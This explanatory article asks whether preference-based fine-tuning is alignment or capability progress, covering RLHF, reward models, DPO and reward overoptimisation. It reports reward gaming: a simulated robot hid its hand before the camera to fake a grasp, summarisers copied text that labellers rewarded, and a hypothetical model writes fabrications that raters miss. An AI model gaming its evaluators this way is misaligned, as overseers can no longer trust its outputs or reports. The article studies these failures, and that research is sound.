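# Is preference-based fine-tuning alignment progress or capability progress?

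## How does preference-based fine-tuning work?

Preference-based fine-tuning methods train a language model on judgements of which of two outputs is better. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work in the late 2010s, and the method has since become a standard step in building commercial AI systems.

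The researchers used this training to align AI systems, that is, to get them to do what their users and designers want. But it also made language models much more useful, and critics argue that the research did more for AI capabilities (what a model can do) than for safety. Much of this dispute depends on what the training does to a model.

### A goal that people recognise but cannot write down

Training a neural network normally requires a formula that scores its outputs, but for many tasks, such as summarising, nobody can write one. A reader can quickly tell which of two summaries of an article is better, but has no equation for "captures the point and invents nothing". Researchers long made do with automatic scores. The most familiar come from *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine-written summary shares with summaries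 by people. These counts can miss differences in meaning. "The merger went through" and "the merger fell through" share three of their four words but have opposite meanings.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to show convincingly that RLHF works on text. It also compared ROUGE scores with the choices of paid labellers. On pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE scored the labellers' choice higher about 57% of the time. On pairs from the study's better models, it did so only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

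Imitation is the other obvious substitute for a formula, but its training objective also doesn't quite match what people want. It rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever the human writer wrote. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce the bad examples in the data along with the good ones.

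The alternative is to learn the missing formula from people's comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was not the first attempt at this, but it made the method work with modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. One network learned to predict these choices, while another learned to act in ways the first scored highly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this backflip was more elegant than the one produced by a reward formula that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

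OpenAI's announcement presents the method as a step towards safe AI. Christiano and colleagues open their paper with both a capability motivation and a safety one. They first observe that hard-to-specify goals limit what reinforcement learning can be used for, and that removing this limit would let machine learning be applied more widely. They also cite worries about misaligned objectives.

### From base model to comparisons

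Preference-based fine-tuning of a language model starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues a text rather than replying to it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of a question about the capital of Italy, which a base model may follow with more quiz questions because one quiz question usually follows another in the training data.

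Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write or choose example answers, and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that took RLHF from single tasks to general instructions. Imitation has to come before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, link the success of later training to whether the model beforehand gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

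The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to one prompt, and a labeller says which is best. Researchers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which carried the method over from games to language models, reports this problem from early trials and says that comparisons were almost as useful. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Their judgements were noisy, with two labellers agreeing on the same pair about 73% of the time.

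### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the model tries, and no team can afford to ask a person each time. The reward model stands in for the person. Engineers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number r, and train it on the comparisons. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

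loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for deriving ratings from pairwise contests. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

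Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were equal, the prediction would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the rejected answer scored one point higher than the preferred one, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss across all pairs.

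This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The gap between two answers' scores reflects what share of labellers prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, whether that answer is a bit clearer or spares the reader a serious mistake. A small improvement that every labeller notices therefore produces a larger gap than a big one that half of them miss.

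Labellers can only evaluate what they see. OpenAI reported that in the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

### Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty

The last step is to train the language model itself again. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers take no part in this step, and the about 31,000 prompts used for it in InstructGPT's training had no human judgements attached.

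Ordinary training methods, which follow the slope of a score back through the network, don't work here because the output is a string of discrete tokens and the score does not vary smoothly with the choice of token. Reinforcement learning needs only samples and their scores. The usual algorithm in this early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It uses an additional network to estimate the expected score, raises the probability of the tokens in answers that beat the estimate, lowers it for answers that fall short, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Since the reward model scores only complete answers, PPO has to spread the credit for one score over all the tokens. Training this way takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for the larger of their two summarisation models, which had 6.7 billion parameters (a GPU is the type of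 chip used to train such models).

If the score were the only consideration, the policy would drift towards text unlike anything the labellers had compared, where the reward model's numbers mean very little. Engineers therefore subtract a charge for drift. The full reward for an output is

R = r − β log(policy probability / starting probability)

The starting probability is the one that the supervised fine-tuned model gives to the same output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an output that training has made four times more likely has 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, subtracted from its reward, while one made four times less likely has 0.14 added. The average of the log ratio over all the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting model, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty. KL divergence is a standard measure of how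 far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the penalty lowers the policy's average reward whenever the policy has moved from its starting model.

For a single token, a penalty of 0.14 is small compared with a one-point gain in score, but the penalty adds up over a longer text. At β = 0.1, an output has to become about 22,000 times likelier before the penalty cancels a full point. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a 48-token summary reaches that ratio when each token becomes 23% likelier.

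Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In some of the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a passage, such as how positive it sounded, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Part of the goal therefore came from the starting model, not from the comparisons. A low β lets the policy raise its score further but increases the risk of over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while true quality falls.

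### Doing without reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning step is the costly and temperamental one, and there are ways round it.

In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the language model, but each answer the user receives takes N times as much computation. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare ROUGE with a reward model as optimization targets. They found that selecting by ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by the reward model.

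*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh sampling. DPO keeps the loss given above but replaces r with β log(policy probability / starting probability). This works because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy.

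### One stage among several

By 2026, preference tuning had become a middle stage in a longer training sequence. *What Broke & Why* gives the order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the result. The judge in preference tuning is also often no longer a person.

One alternative to human labels is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model produces the preference labels and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. The standard example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where the judging model works from a written set of principles. The survey *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from verification because an AI judge still gives a judgement, not an external check of correctness.

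Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is based on such checks. A program tests whether the final number matches the known answer to a maths problem, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The policy samples and updates much as before, but the reward records whether the output passed instead of predicting what a judge would say. A preference reward can cover anything that a judge can compare, from a letter of condolence to a proof, but it inherits the judge's blind spots. A reliable automatic check gives a persuasive wrong answer no reward, but it requires an answer key or a test. Developers may also want to reward qualities besides correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and length. For open-ended tasks, the paper describes a compromise in which an AI judge marks each answer against a list of explicit criteria.

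The preference stage no longer has to use human comparisons, as Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the reasoning version with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of automatic checks and AI judgements. For DPO, they had a large model (Qwen 3, with 32 billion parameters) write the "preferred" answer to each of 200,000 prompts, and a much smaller one (0.6 billion) write the "rejected" answer. Neither a person nor a machine compared the two; the team assumed that the stronger model's answer was better. For the version that answers without visible reasoning, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs built on the same assumption, another 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000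 from longer conversations.

Ettinger and colleagues observe that earlier work treated preference tuning mainly as a way to align models with human values, whereas they treat it as a stage that "drives capability gains beyond what SFT [supervised fine-tuning] alone can provide". Their model got worse when they trained it further to imitate a large Qwen model's answers, but it improved when they trained it on the contrast between those same answers and bad ones. Over the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 67.8 to 75.1, while its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

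## What would make an improvement alignment rather than capability?

The Olmo 3 team and the researchers who saw preference tuning as a way to align models can both be right about the same training run, because people draw the line between alignment and capability in different places. Consider a model that summarises a news article about a town council's vote to close a library. The summary adds that the vote was seven to four, but the article gives no count. This failure could take three forms:

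- **Case A:** The model can't detect the invention. When someone asks whether the article supports "seven to four", it does no better than guessing.
- **Case B:** The model reliably detects the invention when someone asks, but writes it anyway. Raters notice and mark the summary down.
- **Case C:** The model detects the invention, but raters don't notice it. Summaries with made-up counts win as many comparisons as accurate ones, or more.

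Real models give wrong answers both when they don't know the right one, as in case A, and when they do, as in case B. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models on a large set of factual questions, asking each question six times. It counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right every time and as ignorant if it was never right, and left out everything in between. When the prompt was changed, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they knew, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. One model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers. Adding another instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on questions the models knew, but at most about 3% where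 they were ignorant.

People also miss flaws, as they do in case C. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that labellers caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms, so they had been missing many without help.

### What a model tries to do and what it can do

Many alignment researchers separate what a model tries to do from what it is able to do. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition, often called intent alignment, concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because he wrongly thinks his employer prefers them to oranges. The assistant is already aligned, so learning more about his employer's tastes would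 make him better at his job without making him more aligned.

The human comparisons used in preference-based fine-tuning might teach a model what people like in a summary, which is knowledge, or make it act on what it already knew they liked, which is closer to a change of motive. Labellers' approval would rise in both cases, so the rise doesn't show which change occurred.

Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and its training objective doesn't settle the question. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, but people generally don't try to maximise it. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define.

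Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, replaced "trying" with something an experimenter can check. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. In an appendix, they call a model misaligned if it gives a worse answer when the user would prefer a better one, and if two conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of giving the better answer.
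2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants the better answer from those where the user wants the other one.

If a model fails because it lacks the ability, Chen and colleagues call it "just incompetent". They count a model as capable of a task if it can be made to do the task by prompting, direct changes to the network, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, provided that the technique brings out an ability instead of adding one. A model is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires it. Their conditions for misalignment are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned in ways that nobody has found.

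To apply the test, the team gave Codex 158 programming problems, either alone or after three worked solutions. The solutions were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as loops that ran one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

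Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which showed that it met the first condition. The team partly assumed the second, reasoning that a little fine-tuning could teach the model to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy code had confused Codex, which would make the failure one of ability. They thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex was trained on public code, which is full of such bugs. A model trained to continue text should follow buggy code with more buggy code, so Codex was doing what its training rewarded. The misalignment was between what the training rewarded and what the user wanted.

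*Call for research on evaluating alignment* (Barnes, 2021) invited researchers to try the same approach on other models, and commenters pointed out gaps in the definition. One objected that a failure on one quality doesn't prove misalignment, because users want several things at once. A summary might leave out an important caveat, for example, because the user also asked for two sentences. Barnes accepted the point but expected it would rarely change the conclusion for the models of the time. The commenter also argued that someone who sees only a model's outputs can't establish that one task requires another, since the model may have found a way to do the first without the second. Barnes agreed that this part of the test needs assumptions about what happens inside the model.

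In the library example, a model that can't detect the invention (case A) needs more capability, while one that detects it and writes it anyway (case B) needs alignment. Case C is also an alignment failure under the Codex test, because the model could leave the count out and could learn to recognise an instruction to invent nothing. But the raters would need help before further comparisons from them could repair it, and without that help more comparisons might make the invention more common. Case C is less clear under Christiano's definition. If the ratings have led the model to conclude that readers want exact-sounding counts, the model resembles the assistant who buys apples.

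In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues also write that RLHF had improved the alignment of language models "and consequently" their performance on later tasks, citing the summarisation work. If they are right, a better score after preference training doesn't by itself show that the model gained an ability.

### Usefulness as the dividing line

People often use "capability" more loosely, for anything that makes an AI system more useful or desirable to a person or company. Under that definition, alignment research would be a subset of capabilities research, since people want systems that do what they ask. It would still be a small subset. Faster chips, better training algorithms and the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) all made AI more powerful without addressing what it tries to do.

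Defining alignment by results has the opposite problem. A chess engine's programmers intend it to win, so if alignment means doing what they intend, each extra win is alignment progress, and so is the faster chip that made it possible. Either definition settles whether preference-based fine-tuning is alignment or capability before anyone runs an experiment. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide for researchers choosing projects, avoids this by letting the categories overlap. It defines capabilities work as expanding what AI systems can do and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and consistent with human values, and gives RLHF as the most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities.

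Usefulness does mark an important difference between the cases in the library example. Readers prefer summaries without invented votes, so a company has a commercial reason to repair cases A and B. Whether the repair in case C is useful depends on who judges. A reader who repeats the false count in public would have wanted it. A company that watches only its raters' choices would see no gain from it, and might see a loss if raters like precise-looking details. Developers therefore have much less commercial reason to repair failures that raters miss, even though the user is no better off when raters miss them.

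### Whether safety gains more than general ability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) accept that safety and capability often improve together, and ask whether a method improves the balance between them. They recommend measuring each method on both its safety goal and indicators of general ability, such as image classification accuracy or video game scores. They call an incidental gain in general ability a capabilities externality, and advise especially cautious researchers to keep it close to zero.

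They use preference training as an example of the problem. They argue that training a model on people's preferences about summaries, answers and code can amount to making it more generally intelligent, "as users prefer smarter models". They suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty. Since accuracy is plainly a general capability, they advise safety researchers to focus on the other two.

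Hendrycks and Mazeika judge a method by its measured side effects, so their test can reverse the Codex test's answers, even though case A still looks like a problem of accuracy and case B like a problem of honesty. If engineers repair case A by training the model only to spot unsupported numbers, and this barely affects its other abilities, the repair counts as a safety improvement even though the model has learned something new. If they repair case B with training that also makes the model much better at mathematics, the repair may fail the test even though the model now uses what it knows about the invented vote.

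This approach requires separate measures of safety and general ability. Researchers have since tried to disentangle the two by correlating benchmark scores across many models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it "a false dichotomy" to talk about them separately, but also says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. Checking whether that ratio is increasing requires measuring each separately.

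A project with a good ratio can still do more harm than good, because some safety work may be impossible to speed up by adding people. Suppose one essential piece of theory will take 15 years of consecutive work, and dangerous AI is 16 years away. A project that brings dangerous AI forward by two years leaves too little time for the theory, however much other safety work it completes.

### Sorting research by its aims and methods

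In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems but poor descriptions of research. Discoveries have unforeseen effects. RLHF, for example, made language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow domain and belongs in neither category.

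Ngo instead places research on a grid. One axis runs from work on average performance to work on worst-case misbehaviour. The other runs from engineering, through the scientific study of behaviour, to the study of what goes on inside a model. He reserves "capabilities research" for work near the corner for engineering and average performance, such as training larger models. "Alignment research" is work near the opposite corner, where he puts agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. He places RLHF in the engineering row, one step closer to the worst-case end than training larger models. Ngo admits that these placements are subjective.

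A review under the post suggests replacing the average-to-worst-case axis with one that runs from fragile to robust methods. Fragile methods work if developers can tolerate failures and correct each one as it appears, but developers need robust methods if they can't tolerate even one. By that measure, preference training is fairly fragile, because labellers generally have to see a kind of bad answer before training can discourage it.

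On Ngo's grid, how a failure is fixed matters more than which failure it is. Training a larger model until it can detect the invented vote is capabilities research. Using RLHF to stop a model from writing inventions it can already detect is one step away from capabilities research. Looking inside the network to find out why it writes something it can recognise as false is much closer to alignment research. Helping raters notice the invention falls in the middle of the grid, under scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge.

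A commenter on Ngo's post proposes defining alignment research by researchers' goals, as work whose main aim is to make AI aligned. Ngo replies that this would include a company team that builds a frontier model to study its alignment. It would also steer grants towards people who profess the right motives. Nor would goals settle the case of RLHF, since the 2017 paper gave both safety and wider usefulness as reasons for the work. Ngo's grid is more useful for deciding which research to support, but it can't show whether a particular training run left a model better aligned. The Codex test is better suited to that question.

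### Why elicitation is hard to classify

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. If training stops the model in case B from inventing votes, its summaries improve even though it can't do anything new. Under the Codex test, this is an alignment gain, though to a customer or a rival company it looks just like a capability gain.

Ability comes in degrees. Suppose a model writes an accurate summary on 1 attempt in 50, and preference training raises this to 45 in 50. One could say that the model was already capable, or that it gained a reliability it lacked. It helps to ask whether the model could have picked out the accurate summary itself before this training. If it could, the training mostly taught it to use what it knew. If it couldn't, it had written the accurate summary by chance.

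The Codex test has no precise boundary between revealing an ability and adding one. A model counts as already having an ability if fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining can bring it out, but almost all fine-tuning uses far less data. Without the further condition that the training must not add abilities, nearly everything a model learned from people's preferences would count as something it could already do. Barnes gives the example of a model that gets better at adding one-digit numbers after brief training on adding three-digit numbers. If the training only revealed what the model knew, the original model was misaligned, but Barnes has no precise rule for how brief the training must be to support that conclusion.

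Some knowledge may also resist elicitation. Barnes compares it to subconscious knowledge in people, which can guide their actions even though they can't report it. When planning, such a model might use the fact that the vote was invented, but fail every direct question about it. Experimenters would then put it in case A when it belonged in case B. Saunders and colleagues found a milder version of this gap. Their measurements suggested that even large models had knowledge about flaws in answers that they didn't express as criticisms.

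To tell whether a rise in performance is alignment or capability progress, we need to know whether the model already had the ability and whether training changed how it uses that ability for the user.

### Effects on a model and effects on the world

Much of the dispute over preference-based fine-tuning conflates how a training run changed a model with how a line of research affected the world. Researchers can investigate the first by comparing the model before and after training. The second depends on who used the results, what they would have done without them, and what happened next.

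Suppose preference training repairs case B and adds no abilities. The model is better aligned, but it is also easier to sell, and its developer might spend the revenue on a much more powerful model that nobody knows how to align. Research that only improved the first model's alignment would then have hastened the arrival of a more dangerous one. Adding an ability can also help alignment. If a model learns to detect fabrications it used to miss, raters could use it to catch errors that they would otherwise reward.

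For this reason, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that whether a piece of research is beneficial or harmful depends on its place in the wider body of research that eventually leads to superintelligent AI. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* similarly urges researchers to consider who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them. A model that faithfully follows a fraudster's instructions is intent-aligned with the fraudster.

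The word "aligned" makes the two questions easier to confuse. One commenter on Ngo's post recalls complaining when OpenAI began calling its models "aligned", because they expected the term to cause confusion. Others trace the usage to the Codex paper of 2021 and the InstructGPT release of January 2022. Evidence that InstructGPT followed instructions better than its base model doesn't answer a critic who says the method sped up the development of dangerous AI. InstructGPT could be better aligned than its base model even if the critic is right.

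*More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models* suggests tracking how often models behave in misaligned ways, so that companies can see whether their alignment work is keeping up with capabilities. But it describes doing well on this measure over the following few years as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for avoiding dangerous misalignment.

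## What did the summarisation experiments find?

OpenAI researchers tested preference-based fine-tuning on summarisation in 2019 and 2020. In the first study, labellers preferred the models' summaries to those written by people, but the models had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source text. In the second, the researchers supervised their labellers much more closely and trained larger models. These models paraphrased the text instead of copying it, and labellers still preferred their summaries to the human ones.

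### The 2019 models learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and two collections of texts. One, TL;DR (internet slang for "too long; didn't read"), contains Reddit posts with short summaries by the posters. The other pairs CNN and Daily Mail news articles with highlights written for them. Labellers picked the best of four summaries of each text. The team gathered 60,000 of these choices, and kept collecting them during reinforcement learning so that the reward model would stay accurate as the policy changed.

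Labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the human one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found these margins worrying and examined the model's summaries. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

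Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, and 26 of the preference-trained model's contained only statements that the post supported. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 8, because it paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining sentences that didn't belong together. The preference-trained model was also selective about what it copied. It opened 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but almost never when the post began with a greeting like "hi" or "hello". The base model also skipped greetings, though, so this may not have come from the labellers.

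Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. But this doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers also suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is right. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%.

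The model had therefore learned what its labellers rewarded, which wasn't what the designers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it, since good results would show only that the model fitted their judgements.

### Closer supervision in 2020

For the next study, the researchers hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had less reason to rush. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes an onboarding process, a shared chat room and one-on-one video calls. The researchers also read summaries themselves so that they could explain what they wanted. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one of fewer than 48 tokens that faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary.

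Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The difference is within the margin of error, so labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from pairs of summaries that were hard to choose between. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reanalysed the published comparisons and reports that the original researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest kind of pair, two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest. After discussing a pair, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, 22 labellers split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about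 a road trip, while in another all 22 picked the same summary.

Stiennon and colleagues filtered the TL;DR collection down to 123,169 posts and held back about 5% of them for testing. They first trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the posters' own summaries, then collected about 65,000 comparisons. In 2019, continuous collection had made it hard to catch poor labelling in time, so they gathered these comparisons in large batches and kept the reward model fixed while each policy trained.

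They also tested whether the reward models responded to meaning. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, while other people chose it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was less accurate when the improved version was shorter, scoring that version higher 63% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time.

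### Small models beat a much larger one

Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences, it was about 70%.

Part of this advantage came from length. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the limit. Stiennon and colleagues estimated statistically how often labellers would have preferred the model's summary if both summaries had been equally long. This reduced the larger model's win rate from about 70% to 65%. The adjustment may also discount some real quality, because a longer summary can include more of the post.

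Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the important information they included), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on preferences beat those trained by imitation on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model, compared with 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size and 23% of those the posters wrote themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that the preference-trained models could still write inaccurate summaries.

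The researchers then gave the same models news articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. The models had seen news during pretraining but had not been trained to summarise it. The larger model did nearly as well as a model of the same size trained to imitate the news highlights, even though its summaries were much shorter. When adjusted for length, labellers' ratings of its summaries were higher than their ratings of the highlights.

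The highlights were a weak baseline, however. In both studies, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitated such examples perfectly would reproduce both faults.

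### What happens when training goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training several policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asking labellers to judge the summaries. With light training, the summaries improved about as much as the reward model predicted. With more training, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' actual preference levelled off and then fell, until the summaries that the reward model scored highest were ones that labellers liked least.

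In an example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The heavily optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a vulgar request to change a policy that the post never mentioned.

Drawing this curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model's judgements instead. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimised against the smaller models with either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection. Throughout, they could measure both the score being optimised and the gold score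 that the optimisation was supposed to raise.

In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and let a and b be numbers that depend on the reward model. Then the gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, approximately followed

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

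The first term is the benefit of optimising and the second is the harm, which grows faster. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on values of N up to 1,000, and it predicted results well up to 60,000.

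Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which a reward model can mislead. The first is random error. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise that varies just as much, then under simple assumptions an answer that scores two points above average is actually only one point better. This kind of error makes the gains smaller than the scores suggest, but can't by itself turn them into losses. The second is that the reward model learns a rule that holds for the training examples but fails beyond them. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping. They think this second problem causes most of the decline.

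Reward models withstood optimisation better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but both scores peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes.

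The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. In this set-up, a policy trained with the penalty reached no higher gold score at a given distance than one trained without it. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons should help more. Their formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·log k, assuming the coefficients a and b stay the same across rounds.

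Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Win rates again rose and then fell as the trained model moved further from the starting model, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

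All of this concerns the gap between a reward model and the labels it learns from. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. That second gap caused the 2019 model's copying. A reward model that matched the labels perfectly would have removed the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves, but it would still have taught the 2019 model to copy.

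### The judges had also supplied the preferences

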